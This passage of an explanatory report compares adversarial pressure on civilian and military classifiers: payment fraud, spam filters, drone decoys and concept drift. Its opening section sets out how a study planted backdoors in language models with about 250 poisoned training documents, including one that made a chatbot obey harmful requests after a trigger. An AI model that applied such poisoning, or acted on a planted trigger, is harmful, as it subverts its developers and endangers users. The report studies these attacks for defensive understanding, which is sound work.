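The limits on learning from false labels depend on the share of training examples that an opponent controls, but the success of some poisoning attacks seems to depend on the number instead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers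 inside a model. Because larger models need more text, the largest was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest.

The team hid poisoned documents in the models' training text. Each consisted of a genuine passage and a trigger phrase, followed by several hundred randomly chosen words and word fragments. A poisoned model should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the share needed fell about 22-fold as the models grew.

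A second experiment varied the share directly. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model on data in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had read, whatever their share. The result was the same when the team trained a finished chatbot further on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

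Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that nothing in the genuine text contradicts the poison. In the earlier gift-card example, the opponent needed 100 false purchases because 100 genuine ones showed the opposite. If the data had contained no genuine gift-card purchases, far fewer false ones might have been enough. Likewise, ordinary documents almost never contain a made-up trigger phrase, so adding more of them does not correct the false lesson.

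This is consistent with Kearns and Li's formula, which concerns the average error on inputs like those in training. A backdoor barely affects that average because the trigger phrase almost never appears in such inputs. But the attacker can add the phrase to whichever input matters, so a model could pass every test on ordinary inputs and still fail when the attacker chooses.

The result has limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and to measure, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text. The team did not test models above 13 billion parameters. ExecutiveGov, a US trade publication, describes the finding as applying to a language model "of any size", which goes beyond the experiments. It also reports that the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform. If so, an officer's assistant and a student's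 could be trained on the same poisoned web pages, and the hostile share of their training data would be identical.

A few hostile inputs can also outweigh many honest ones when people make the final judgement. In late 2025, two NATO bodies ran an exercise in which experienced military planners had to tell trustworthy information about a fictional region from false information. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, the planners repeatedly ignored accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated news video and ordered military action because of it.

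This account comes from Reality Defender, which made the false material and sells software to detect it. It omits the number of participants and what planners did without the video. The exercise also included hostile analysis tools, so the video wasn't the only crafted input. The account is weak evidence of how often soldiers would be fooled, but it illustrates how a share can mislead. One false video among 50 reports is a crafted share of about 2%, but a planner who believes the video in effect gives it a weight of 100%.

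### Opponents who choose how often to attack

So far we have treated the share of hostile inputs as given. In practice, opponents decide how often to attack, and they take the defences into account. Game theorists study this with inspection games. In *Inspection games* (2002), Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir trace these models to the arms control problems of the 1960s, where an inspector with limited resources has to catch a state that may be cheating. Later uses include auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

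In the simplest version, a defender can check an input at cost c, and a check always reveals an attack. Missing an attack costs L, which is larger than c. The attacker gains g from an attack and pays a penalty K if the defender checks, with K larger than g. If the defender always checks, nobody attacks and the checks waste money, but if the defender then stops checking, everybody attacks and checking becomes worthwhile again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes this cycle and shows that the only stable outcome is for both sides to vary their behaviour at random.

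The rates follow from one line of algebra each. Let x be the fraction of inputs that are attacks. Checking an input costs the defender c, and not checking costs xL on average. The defender is willing to mix the two only if they cost the same, so

x = c/L.

Let y be the fraction of inputs the defender checks. An attack brings the attacker g − yK on average, and honest behaviour brings nothing, so the attacker is willing to mix the two only if y = g/K. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives the same results for crime and policing, with a reward for detecting a crime in place of the loss L. It notes the odd feature that each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs. If attacks become more profitable, the attack share stays the same and the defender checks more often.

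The attack share falls as the stakes rise. If a check costs €2 and a missed attack costs €200, 1% of inputs are attacks. If a missed attack costs €20,000, only 0.01% are. Although the share differs a hundredfold, the defender loses the same amount in both cases, because at this balance an input costs €2 on average whether or not the defender checks it.

European payments fit this pattern surprisingly well. The table uses 2024 figures from the EBA and ECB, and its last column is the product of the other two.

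| Payment | Average fraud | Fraud share by number | Fraud per payment made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | €76 | 0.015% | 1.1 cents |
| Electronic money | €105 | 0.011% | 1.2 cents |
| Cash withdrawals | €363 | 0.005% | 1.8 cents |
| Direct debits | €1,516 | 0.0004% | 0.6 cents |
| Credit transfers | €2,155 | 0.002% | about 4 cents |

The fraud share generally falls as the average fraud gets larger. The highest share is almost 40 times the lowest, while the fraud per payment varies only about sevenfold. The model predicts this pattern if banks pay similar amounts for each check and make checks about equally often.

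Five kinds of payment are too few to prove the model, though, and there are other explanations. Many fraudulent direct debits probably go unreported. The EBA and ECB suggest that thieves attack transfers less often because banks apply stronger identity checks to them, which forces thieves to deceive victims one at a time.

### Stronger checks and the thieves' response

Strong customer authentication means that the payer must give two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code on a phone. EU law requires it for electronic payments within the European Economic Area, with exemptions for cases such as small contactless purchases. It may not be compulsory outside the area, which may help to explain why fraud's share of card payments is about 17 times as high there as in domestic payments. The cards come from the same banks and many of the thieves may be the same people, so a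 researcher who ranked opponents by that share could wrongly conclude that thieves abroad are 17 times as aggressive.

Authentication probably accounts for only part of the gap. Within the area, card payments without it had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. Outside the area, they had about three times the rate by value and four times by number. But even authenticated payments had a much higher fraud rate outside the area than inside it. The EBA and ECB mention poor cross-border cooperation between payment companies as another factor.

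These ratios could also understate the effect of authentication, because banks often skip it for payments they already consider safe. Among credit transfers, there is even more fraud in the authenticated ones, since banks apply the check to the larger and riskier transfers.

The EBA and ECB also suspect that thieves aim at exempted payments. They note that fraud rates for remote card payments without authentication ranged from 0.01% to 0.17% by value, depending on the exemption, and were mostly above the 0.033% for all card payments. But the rate for all remote card payments was 0.091%, near the middle of that range, so the comparison is weak evidence that thieves adapt. A better test would follow the same kind of payment before and after a bank introduced an exemption.

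### Where war breaks the model

The formula c/L depends on several assumptions, and war violates most of them. The first is that a check never fails. Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, contrasts the standard game, in which tests are costly but perfect, with one in which signals cost nothing but can be wrong in either direction. Keeping the cost and letting a check catch only a fraction h of attacks, checking costs c + x(1 − h)L and not checking still costs xL. They are equal when

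x = c/(hL).

If better disguises cut the chance that a check catches an attack from 100% to 50%, the share of inputs that are attacks doubles, even though the stakes and the resources each check requires stay the same.

A second assumption is that getting caught hurts the opponent. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an opponent who may cheat several times, in a game that ends as soon as the inspector catches a violation. That suits arms control, where discovery can wreck a treaty. Shooting down a drone doesn't end the game, because Russia can launch more the next night. If the penalty K is smaller than the gain g, then g − yK is positive however often the defender checks, so the opponent always expects to gain by attacking. The number of attacks then depends on how many the opponent has the resources to launch.

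The same happens outside war. Someone who tries millions of stolen passwords on an online shop loses almost nothing when the shop rejects one, so they send as many as they can, and the share of hostile inputs reflects their supply of passwords. This assumption therefore separates opponents who fear detection, such as an employee fiddling expenses or a state that has signed a treaty, from those who don't. Both groups include civilians and soldiers.

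Decoys contradict the third assumption, that an attacker wants to avoid the check. If the check is an expensive missile, the decoy succeeds when the defender fires. Frontliner puts the price of a Gerbera decoy at $2,000–3,000 and that of a Shahed at $50,000–70,000, and reports that Ukrainian air defences cannot tell them apart. These are one outlet's figures, taken partly from open sources. If they are right, a decoy costs 3–6% as much as an armed drone, and when 40 of every 100 drones are decoys, they account for only 2–4% of what Russia spends on all 100. An opponent can therefore greatly raise the crafted share for little money, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean great effort.

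The inspection game still applies here if armed drones count as the attacks and firing counts as the check. Suppose a shot costs m and always hits, an armed drone that gets through costs L, and the crew can't tell which drones are armed. Firing at every drone is worthwhile as long as the armed fraction is above m/L. If a shot costs $100,000 and a hit on a power station costs $1 million, that threshold is 10%, so Russia could make up to 90% of its drones decoys before Ukraine did better by holding fire. The limit on decoys rises with L, so higher stakes allow a larger share of decoys here, while in the card-payment version they reduce the share of attacks.

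Russia's actual mix is about 40% decoys, far below that invented limit, presumably because Russia wants the damage that armed drones do and launches as many of them as its factories can supply. The decoy share doesn't show how hard the crew's task is. At 40%, a crew that can't tell decoys from armed drones wastes two shots in five, while a crew with a good classifier wastes hardly any.

An opponent may also choose to wait. Zhang and colleagues observe that once defenders have detected an adversarial attack, it is often trivial to update the model against that example. An attacker with a trick that works therefore has a reason to save it for an occasion important enough to justify losing it. A thief has less reason to wait, since an unused trick earns nothing and a rival may use it first. An army preparing for an invasion might leave a classifier alone for years and then attack it thousands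 of times in one morning. Until that morning, the hostile share of the classifier's inputs would be close to zero, which an observer could easily mistake for safety.

### Choosing the disguise

The inspection game lets opponents choose how often to attack but not how well to disguise each attack. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), one of the first papers to treat classification as a game, added that choice. In its model, the attacker's payoff falls with each feature of an input that it changes and rises if a hostile input gets through. For each hostile input, the attacker finds the change that fools the classifier with the smallest loss, and makes that change only if the gain is larger than the loss.

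The classifier in turn checks whether each harmless-seeming input could be an easily altered hostile one. In tests on spam, it did much better than a classifier trained in the ordinary way. The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, which is a strong assumption for spammers and a stronger one for an enemy army.

The spam filter described earlier blocks messages that score 4 or more, and each added "agenda" lowers the score by 2. Suppose that a delivered message earns the spammer 3 cents, that each added word costs 1 cent because it makes the advertisement less persuasive, and that equal numbers of spam messages start with scores of 5, 7 and 9. A message at 5 needs one added word and a message at 7 needs two, so the spammer disguises both. A message at 9 would need three, which would use up the whole profit, so the spammer leaves it alone. Two-thirds of the spam is therefore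 crafted.

The filter's owner now halves the weight of "agenda", so each use lowers the score by only 1. The spammer still finds it worthwhile to add the two words that a message at 5 needs, but not the four that a message at 7 needs. Only a third of the spam is now crafted, although the spammer is as greedy and clever as before. The change also sends genuine messages about an office lottery to the spam folder, which the crafted share doesn't measure either.

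## How fast an opponent changes the inputs

In the last example, the filter's owner halved the weight of "agenda" and the spammer responded once. In practice, both would keep adapting. The owner could change the weights again a week later, and the spammer could respond that same evening. The damage depends partly on how quickly each side acts, which the hostile share doesn't measure.

### What changes, and who causes it

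A classifier works best while new inputs resemble its training data. Researchers call a departure from that data "drift", and it can happen in several ways. The inputs may change, as when customers spend more in December but commit no more fraud. The mix of classes may change, as when thieves double their attempts without changing their methods. Or the correct label for the same input may change.

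Russia's use of jet-powered drones against Ukraine changed the correct label for some fast radar tracks. Before mid-2025, an object flying towards a city at 500 kilometres per hour was very probably a missile. Then Russia began to use the Geran-3, a jet-powered relative of the Shahed, in large attacks. The Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026) quotes Yurii Ihnat of the Ukrainian Air Force as saying that it "appears on radar like a cruise missile". A program that labelled tracks by speed would have started mistaking these drones for missiles, because their tracks looked the same.

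These changes need different repairs. If only the mix of classes changes, the owner can rescale the old probabilities with Elkan's correction. If the right answer changes, the owner needs new examples with correct labels. Malware detectors mostly need new examples. *ADAPT* (2025) attributes drift in malware detection to changes in both harmless and malicious programs, but mainly to malicious ones, whose behaviour keeps evolving.

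Drift also differs by cause. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, separate drift that a model's own predictions cause from "intrinsic" drift, which would happen anyway. Reactive drift is the hostile part of the first kind. For example, spammers abandon wording that a filter blocks and send more of the wording it lets through. The December shopping rush causes intrinsic drift, because it would happen whatever the filter did.

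Ordinary drift detectors show that the data have changed but not why. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment to find the cause. For, say, 1,000 inputs, the program labels everything in one region "harmless" and everything in another "hostile", regardless of the real classifier's output. It then swaps the labels for the next 1,000. If inputs shift toward whichever region is currently labelled harmless, the senders are reacting. On artificial data, the method usually detected strong reactions, and it raised a false alarm in at most 20% of runs with no reaction.

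The experiment requires the owner to give some inputs arbitrary answers. A mail provider could do that with a small fraction of messages, although Gower-Winter and colleagues found that smaller fractions made reactions harder to detect. An air-defence commander can't let a random tenth of armed drones through to learn whether Russia is reacting. The experiment is the cleanest test of reactive drift, but it is hardly available in war, where intelligence reports and wreckage may reveal the cause of a change instead.

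### A budget for change

A variation budget limits how far the true situation moves, whereas a corruption budget limits how far an opponent can falsify the results a program sees. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi introduced variation budgets in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013). They applied them in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) to the slot-machine problem, which is like the bank's choice between two fraud filters. The budget, V, limits the sum, over all T rounds, of the largest change in any filter's true average score from one round to the next. If one filter's score drops from 0.6 to 0.4 when thieves switch methods and later returns to 0.6, that adds 0.4 to the sum, whether each change happens in one jump or a thousand small steps.

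The program's loss is the difference between its total score and that of somebody who always knew which filter was currently best. For a fixed number of filters, the worst-case loss of the best possible program grows as

V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

With a million payments and a budget of 1, the loss is 10,000 points out of a possible million, ignoring constants. If the filters' scores never changed, good programs would lose about the square root of the number of payments, or 1,000 points.

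To show how so little change can cause such a large loss, the proof divides the million payments into 100 blocks of 10,000. In each block, one filter chosen at random is better by 0.01. Each switch uses at most 0.01 of the budget, so the 100 blocks use no more than 1. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes roughly 1/0.01², or 10,000, observations, and by then the block is over. The program can therefore do little better than guess, which loses 0.01 on about half of the payments, or 5,000 in total. Older results don't help, because each block's better filter is chosen independently, and recent results alone are too few to identify it.

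Dividing the formula by T gives an average loss of (V/T)^(1/3) per input, so the loss depends on the change per input, not per day. Suppose a bank judges 10 million payments a month, an air-defence force judges 5,000 drones, and V is 1 a month for both. The average loss is then about 0.5% for the bank and 6% for the air-defence force. By this measure, the air-defence force may face faster change than the bank simply because it has fewer examples, even if its opponent is no quicker.

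Besbes and colleagues found that if V grows more slowly than T, some program's average loss eventually shrinks to zero, but if V grows in proportion to T, no program can achieve this. This threshold doesn't separate military from civilian AI, because any opponent who keeps changing at a steady pace makes V grow in proportion to T, and both card thieves and armies do so. In that case, the average loss rises smoothly with the pace of change, from about 1% when V/T is one in a million to about 10% when it is one in a thousand.

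Better feedback reduces the damage. In one version of the problem, the loss is bowl-shaped and each result also shows, with some noise, which way to adjust. The best program's loss then grows only as √(VT), or about 1,000 in the example instead of 10,000. But V counts a change the same way whether Christmas shoppers or thieves caused it.

### Whether retraining ever settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies data that depend on the model in use. For example, a traffic forecast changes which roads drivers take, and a spam filter changes what spammers write. People respond to each new model, and their responses become the training data for the next. Sometimes this process reaches a stable model, one that would not change if it were retrained on the data that result from its use.

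In an invented example, a bank estimates the average size of a fraudulent payment and checks payments near that size more closely. Thieves respond by lowering their average by s euros for every euro the estimate rises, so the average fraud is 180 − s × (the estimate) euros. Each month the bank replaces its estimate with the average it has just observed.

| Month | Estimate if s = 0.5 | Estimate if s = 1 | Estimate if s = 1.2 |
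|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| 2 | €130 | €80 | €60 |
| 3 | €115 | €100 | €108 |
| 4 | €123 | €80 | €50 |
| 5 | €119 | €100 | €120 |
| 6 | €121 | €80 | €37 |

If s is 0.5, the estimate settles at €120. If s is 1, it alternates forever. If s is 1.2, the swings grow until some other limit stops them, such as that payments can't be negative.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Let ε be the population's sensitivity, which is the furthest the data can move when the model's numbers move by one unit. In the example, ε is s. Let γ be the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends upwards as the model leaves its best setting. Let β be its smoothness constant, which limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change by one unit. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining is certain to settle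 if

ε < γ/β.

For squared error, the usual loss when estimating an average, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is 1, which matches the table.

This limit is a better candidate for a threshold between kinds than the variation budget's split. A defender can finish retraining when the opponent changes the inputs more slowly than the limit, but may never catch up with a faster opponent. If wartime enemies were above the limit and all civilian opponents were below it, the two settings would differ in kind in the sense used here.

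Beyond the limit, retraining might still settle, because Perdomo and colleagues prove only that it can fail to, but there is no guarantee. Sensitivity is also a worst case over all possible models, and a population might react strongly only to models that nobody would use. The theorem also requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere, so it doesn't cover large neural networks, whose losses have many dips and flat stretches. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there is no guarantee if any one of the three assumptions fails.

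In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, so no stable model exists. In a hypothetical military version, a classifier predicts tanks in the woods, so the enemy drives them along the roads. Its owners retrain it to predict tanks on the roads, and the enemy moves them back into the woods. Retraining keeps switching the forecast between woods and roads, although the best forecast is an even chance of each.

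The hostile share also affects the limit. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let only a share r of the data react to the model while the rest drifts for its own reasons. The condition then becomes

rε < γ/β.

If 40% of the data react, retraining tolerates 2.5 times as much sensitivity as it would if all of them did. If 0.015% react, it tolerates over 6,000 times as much. But r is the share in the training data, so card payments are not necessarily safer than drones, even though a much smaller share of them is fraudulent. Banks often train on a sample in which they have raised the proportion of fraud. If half the training examples are frauds, r is about one half, and retraining tolerates only twice as much sensitivity as it would if all the data reacted.

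Losses and the number of retrainings needed can both grow before the limit at which retraining fails. In Lee and Zrnic's bound, the loss from following a moving target contains the factor 1/(1 − g), where g is rεβ/γ. The factor is 2 when g is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The number of retrainings grows in the same way. Getting the bank's estimate from €20 away to within a cent takes at most about 15 rounds if g is 0.5, but up to 760 if it is 0.99, which is 63 years at one round a month.

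By then the thieves would have thought of something new. The theorem's main weakness as a test of war is that it assumes the same model always leads to the same data, whenever its owner deploys it. An enemy who invents a faster drone changes how the data respond to the model. Lee and Zrnic allow for outside change, but only in the part of the data that doesn't react to the model.

The theorem is also hard to apply to real data. With finite samples the proven limit is half as high, and the number of fresh examples that the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features. For a sensitivity of 0.4, a tolerance of 0.1 and data with 51 features, the proof requires more than 10^71 examples if the hidden constant is 1. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they generated the applicants' reactions from a formula, so the test doesn't show how strongly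 real borrowers react, let alone thieves or armies.

### Two clocks

A simpler comparison, the adaptation ratio, uses only times. It is A/D, where A is the time an opponent needs to find a new method once the old one stops working, and D is the time the defender needs to notice the new method, retrain and deploy a defence. Like the wider test, the ratio is a proposal, not an established measure.

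Suppose a method works perfectly until the defence arrives and not at all afterwards. Each cycle then lasts A + D days, and the defender is exposed for D of them. The exposed fraction of the time is

D/(A + D) = 1/(1 + A/D).

At a ratio of 1 the defender is exposed half of the time, and at a ratio of 10 about 9% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues give rough timescales for D in military AI, in a sketch of how two sides respond to each other. They estimate that developing a patch or countermeasure takes days to weeks, deploying a software update takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They call the time to notice an attack "highly variable", since it depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts. The table uses values within these ranges and assumes that an opponent needs two weeks to find a new method.

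| Defender | D | Ratio A/D | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices in a day, patches in a week | 8 days | 1.75 | 36% |
| Same, and needs three more weeks to train crews | 29 days | 0.48 | 67% |
| Notices after 60 days, patches in a week | 67 days | 0.21 | 83% |

Halving the patching time would save less than four days in each row. The slow observer could save 59 days by noticing within a day, as the first defender does. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, where speed mattered at every step, from recognising that the enemy had defeated a device to issuing its replacement.

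The exposed fraction changes smoothly with the ratio, with no threshold, as long as the opponent waits until a method stops working before looking for another. If the opponent has the next method ready, A is close to zero and the defender is exposed nearly all the time. Some opponents change methods before the defence responds. Phishing campaigns, which use fake messages and login pages to steal passwords, are often over within hours. If a page lasts 12 hours and a list of known bad pages takes a day to include it, the list is always too late. The defender does face a threshold here, because a defence aimed at one page is useless if it takes longer to build than the page lasts. But phishing is a civilian example, and a filter that has learned what fake pages have in common can avoid the threshold.

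### How fast thieves and malware writers move

Card-fraud detection has some of the best evidence on delay. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues worked with a payment company and used more than 75 million online card payments from 2013 to 2015, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Their classifier retrains once a day. Investigators check the cards behind its most suspicious alerts, about 100 a day in the experiments, so the next day's classifier can learn from what they find. Labels for all other payments arrive days or weeks later, when a cardholder disputes a payment or enough time passes without a dispute.

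The team compared classifiers trained on different data by counting how many of the 100 cards checked each day were really victims of fraud.

| Training data | 2014–15 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment from the last 7 days, correctly labelled (impossible in practice) | 30 | 25 |
| Every payment from 8 earlier days, labels a week late | 25 | 21 |
| Investigators' findings only | 32 | 32 |
| Two classifiers averaged, one using late labels and one using investigators' findings | 37 | 35 |

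With a week's delay, the investigators found four or five fewer victims a day, out of a possible 25 or 30. Training on the small daily set of findings more than made up for that, probably because the findings cover the most suspicious payments, the same sort the classifier has to rank. But the findings were a poor guide to ordinary payments, and a classifier trained only on them was the worst of the group at ranking all payments by risk.

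The fraudsters seem to have changed their methods slowly. In a further test, with labels 15 days late, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier once and never updated it. Over the ten months of 2014–15 it found 23 victims a day, against 24 for one that retrained daily on late labels. Over the four and a half months of 2013 the figures were 20 and 24. (The paper states in one sentence that the classifier that was never updated did better, but its table shows the reverse.) Either fraud as a whole changed slowly, or late labels removed most of the benefit of retraining. To imitate a sudden change, the team joined payments from two separate months. The classifier with the late labels then lost 12.5% of its hits, and the combined one lost 7.7%.

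These payments are more than a decade old, and an average can hide one gang that changes its methods every day. But thieves face delays too. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that a thief learns little from a payment that goes through, because an investigator may still block the card later. The thief may lose a stolen card with each experiment, and a classifier that keeps retraining is harder to study. A thief with unlimited cards could use each one once and finish before the classifier changed, so the thief's speed depends partly on money.

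Malware writers can adapt more easily because they can test their programs before they attack. *Trident* (2026) reports that they often submit early versions to public tools such as VirusTotal, which checks a file with many antivirus products, and keep changing the code until nothing detects it. A is therefore close to zero for any detector that the public tools include. *Trident* also reports that a detector trained at one point in time gradually degrades as new malware stops resembling its training data.

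Defenders are also late to detect changes. The most common drift detectors monitor a classifier's error rate, which requires true labels immediately. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), malware labels usually arrive after a significant delay. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore looks for changes in the files themselves. This is faster, but it can miss cases where the correct label changes while the inputs look the same, as when a jet drone looks like a cruise missile.

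### Faster drones over Ukraine

Russia's switch to jet-powered drones shows how long a change of equipment takes. According to The Defence Blog, the Geran-3 appeared in large attacks in late July 2025. Colonel Alexander Zaruba, a researcher at a Ukrainian weapons-testing institute, counted 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025 and 1,400 in the first months of 2026. According to Welsch, the faster Geran-4 was first seen in summer 2025 and entered serial production in January 2026.

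Ukraine's interception rate had improved through the spring of 2026, but Welsch found that it fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, mainly because of faster drones. The share that got through rose by a third, from 9.9% to 13.2%. Welsch estimates that this led to 160 additional hits, meaning drones that would have been intercepted at June's rate. Because Russia launched fewer drones in July, the total that got through rose by only about 73, from roughly 569 to 642. Counts for October conflict, putting interception at either 75% or 87%, so it is unclear whether the defenders have caught up since.

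On these dates, Russia took about a year to turn a new drone into a measurable drop in interception. Ukraine noticed the jets at once, so a failure to notice them didn't cause the drop. According to The Defence Blog, the faster drones leave mobile gun crews too little time to aim and outrun some of the interceptor drones Ukraine built to catch Shaheds. A defender can classify such a drone correctly and still fail to intercept it. The drop is therefore good evidence of an arms race but weak evidence that the new drones fooled classifiers.

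The Defence Blog reports that Russia sent the Geran-3 after Ukrainian gun crews became effective against slow Shaheds, and added the Geran-4 after interceptor drones began to catch the Geran-3. The model of two clocks assumes this pattern, but each new drone also needed engines, factories and test flights, while a thief can change the amount of the next payment in seconds.

Armies can change faster when they don't need new hardware. Welsch reports that Russia first flattened the paths of its ballistic missiles, then made their final approach steeper after Patriot crews had partly learned to handle the flatter paths. American GPS-guided shells reportedly lost much of their accuracy in Ukraine once Russian forces jammed the satellite signals. Jamming changes the receiver's input without any redesign of the target, so it may be closer in speed to rewording spam than to developing a new aircraft.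 But the shell has no classifier to retrain, so its makers have to find another fix.

### How each side learns that it was wrong

Both clocks depend on feedback. When a thief gets a payment past the bank, the cardholder eventually sees it on a statement and demands the money back. These corrections come late, and some never come, but the bank's customers have a reason to report its mistakes.

Investigators' findings arrive faster but are biased, because they cover only the payments that the classifier already suspected. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard correction that gives more weight to types of payment that investigators rarely see. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 73% to 68% in one data set and to 59% in the other, apparently because the correction gave less weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. An army that inspects only the targets it has fired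 at has the same bias, because its classifier never gets labels for the vehicles it passed over.

How much an army learns about its program's mistakes depends on the task. Air defenders around a city find out about a missed drone within minutes, when it explodes, which is far sooner than a bank hears about fraud from a cardholder. If a program that searches camera images of a field for tanks mistakes a tank under a net for a bush, its operators may never find out, because the tank stays where it is and nobody reports the mistake. Some civilian mistakes also go unnoticed, such as malware that nobody finds or a fraudulent direct debit that the customer never queries.

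A mistaken strike can be worse than no feedback. When a missile hits a convincing dummy, the film may appear to show a burning tank. Unless somebody inspects the wreck, the crew records a success, and the next version of the classifier may train on the dummy as a genuine tank. The enemy has learned that the dummy works, while the side that fired doesn't yet know it has a problem to fix.

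## How much of the physical scene the opponent controls

Scene control, the last of the three measures, is the extent to which an opponent can arrange what the sensors record. An army that puts a dummy tank in a field arranges one object in the enemy's pictures, but it doesn't choose the camera's height, the time of the flight or whether a second drone follows with a different sensor. Scene control has no agreed unit, so the closest thing to a measurement is a scale.

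### Six levels of control

| Level | What the opponent can arrange | Civilian example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No part of what the sensors record | Weather forecasting | Predicting when an engine part will wear out |
| One object's surface | Paint, clothing, stickers, nets | A wig at a face check | Camouflage paint on a truck |
| Placement of objects | Which objects are there, and where | Knocking over a stop sign | Dummy tanks, decoy drones |
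| Emitted signals | Radio, radar, light or sound that the sensors pick up | A recorded voice played to a voice assistant | A fake radio call |
| The whole view | Everything in front of the sensor | A face check that the applicant does at home | Smoke over a field, though it only blanks the view |
| The data channel | The data on its way from the sensor to the classifier | A false video fed to a face check in place of the camera's | Altered pictures in a drone's video link |

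This proposed scale runs roughly from less control to more, but an opponent can reach a high level without reaching the lower ones. Someone who fakes a radio call, for example, controls a signal but no physical object. An opponent with access to the data channel can replace whatever the sensor recorded, so what is in front of the lens no longer matters.

An analyst also has to state how much of the area the opponent controls and for how long, just as a hostile share has to come with a unit and a time window. The analyst should record the level of control that opponents regularly reach. A skilled intruder can break into almost any network, so a scale based on the worst conceivable attack would put nearly every system at the top.

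### Limited and unlimited changes

The scale shows where an opponent can reach but not what the opponent is free to do there. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by the inputs they are free to submit, which it calls their action space.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can see it | None found that requires it |
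| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed visibly as long as the content survives | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing both a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that still does a certain job | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
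| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever a thief holds up to unlock a stolen phone |

Most research on defences at the time dealt with tiny changes to inputs. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker received a randomly chosen input and could alter it only within a small numerical distance. They looked for a real product whose attackers faced that limit and found no compelling case. Numerical distance is also a poor guide to what people notice, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible but counts as a large change.

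The usual example of a hostile input was a stop sign with a subtle pattern that makes a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over.

Limited and unlimited changes need different defences, as the earlier spam filter shows. It blocks messages that score 4 or more, and each added "agenda" lowers the score by 2. If a spammer may add only one word, and no word lowers the score more than "agenda" does, every message that scores 6 or more stays blocked. The owner can check this guarantee with arithmetic. Halving the weight of "agenda" extends it to messages that score 5, provided no other word then lowers the score more.

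If the spammer can add as many words as they like, they can lower any message's score as far as they need, as long as some word has a negative weight. The owner could remove all the negative weights so that adding words never helps, but the filter could then no longer use words like "agenda" as evidence that mail is genuine. Otherwise the owner needs evidence that the spammer can't alter so easily, such as the history of the sender's address. A safety margin around each input can protect against limited changes, but an attacker with no limits needs to find only one input anywhere that the system gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often assume a motivated attacker can beat their statistical malware detectors, and use them where few attackers will make the effort.

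Hiding a real tank and building a dummy one differ in a similar way. A disguised tank still has to drive and shoot, so it is a content-constrained input. A dummy only has to look like a tank, so its builder can use wood, rubber or any other material, within the limits of money and realism.

An opponent with more access to a system's input may also have less freedom in what to show it. A phone thief can hold up anything but has to work through the camera. An intruder in a drone's video link could replace the whole picture, but might make only small changes so that the analysts don't notice.

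### A Jeep with printed patches

To measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model, Zhang and colleagues altered the image files directly, which amounts to controlling the data channel. They ruled out this kind of access in their battlefield scenario because an enemy who had broken into the network could do worse things than change pixels. The enemy in that scenario had to alter physical objects or signals.

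To test this, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote site with dense foliage, high desert and some buildings while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some runs they put patches, which are printed patterns computed to confuse a detector, on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. They then ran the video through three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images. The team computed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, which favored the attacker.

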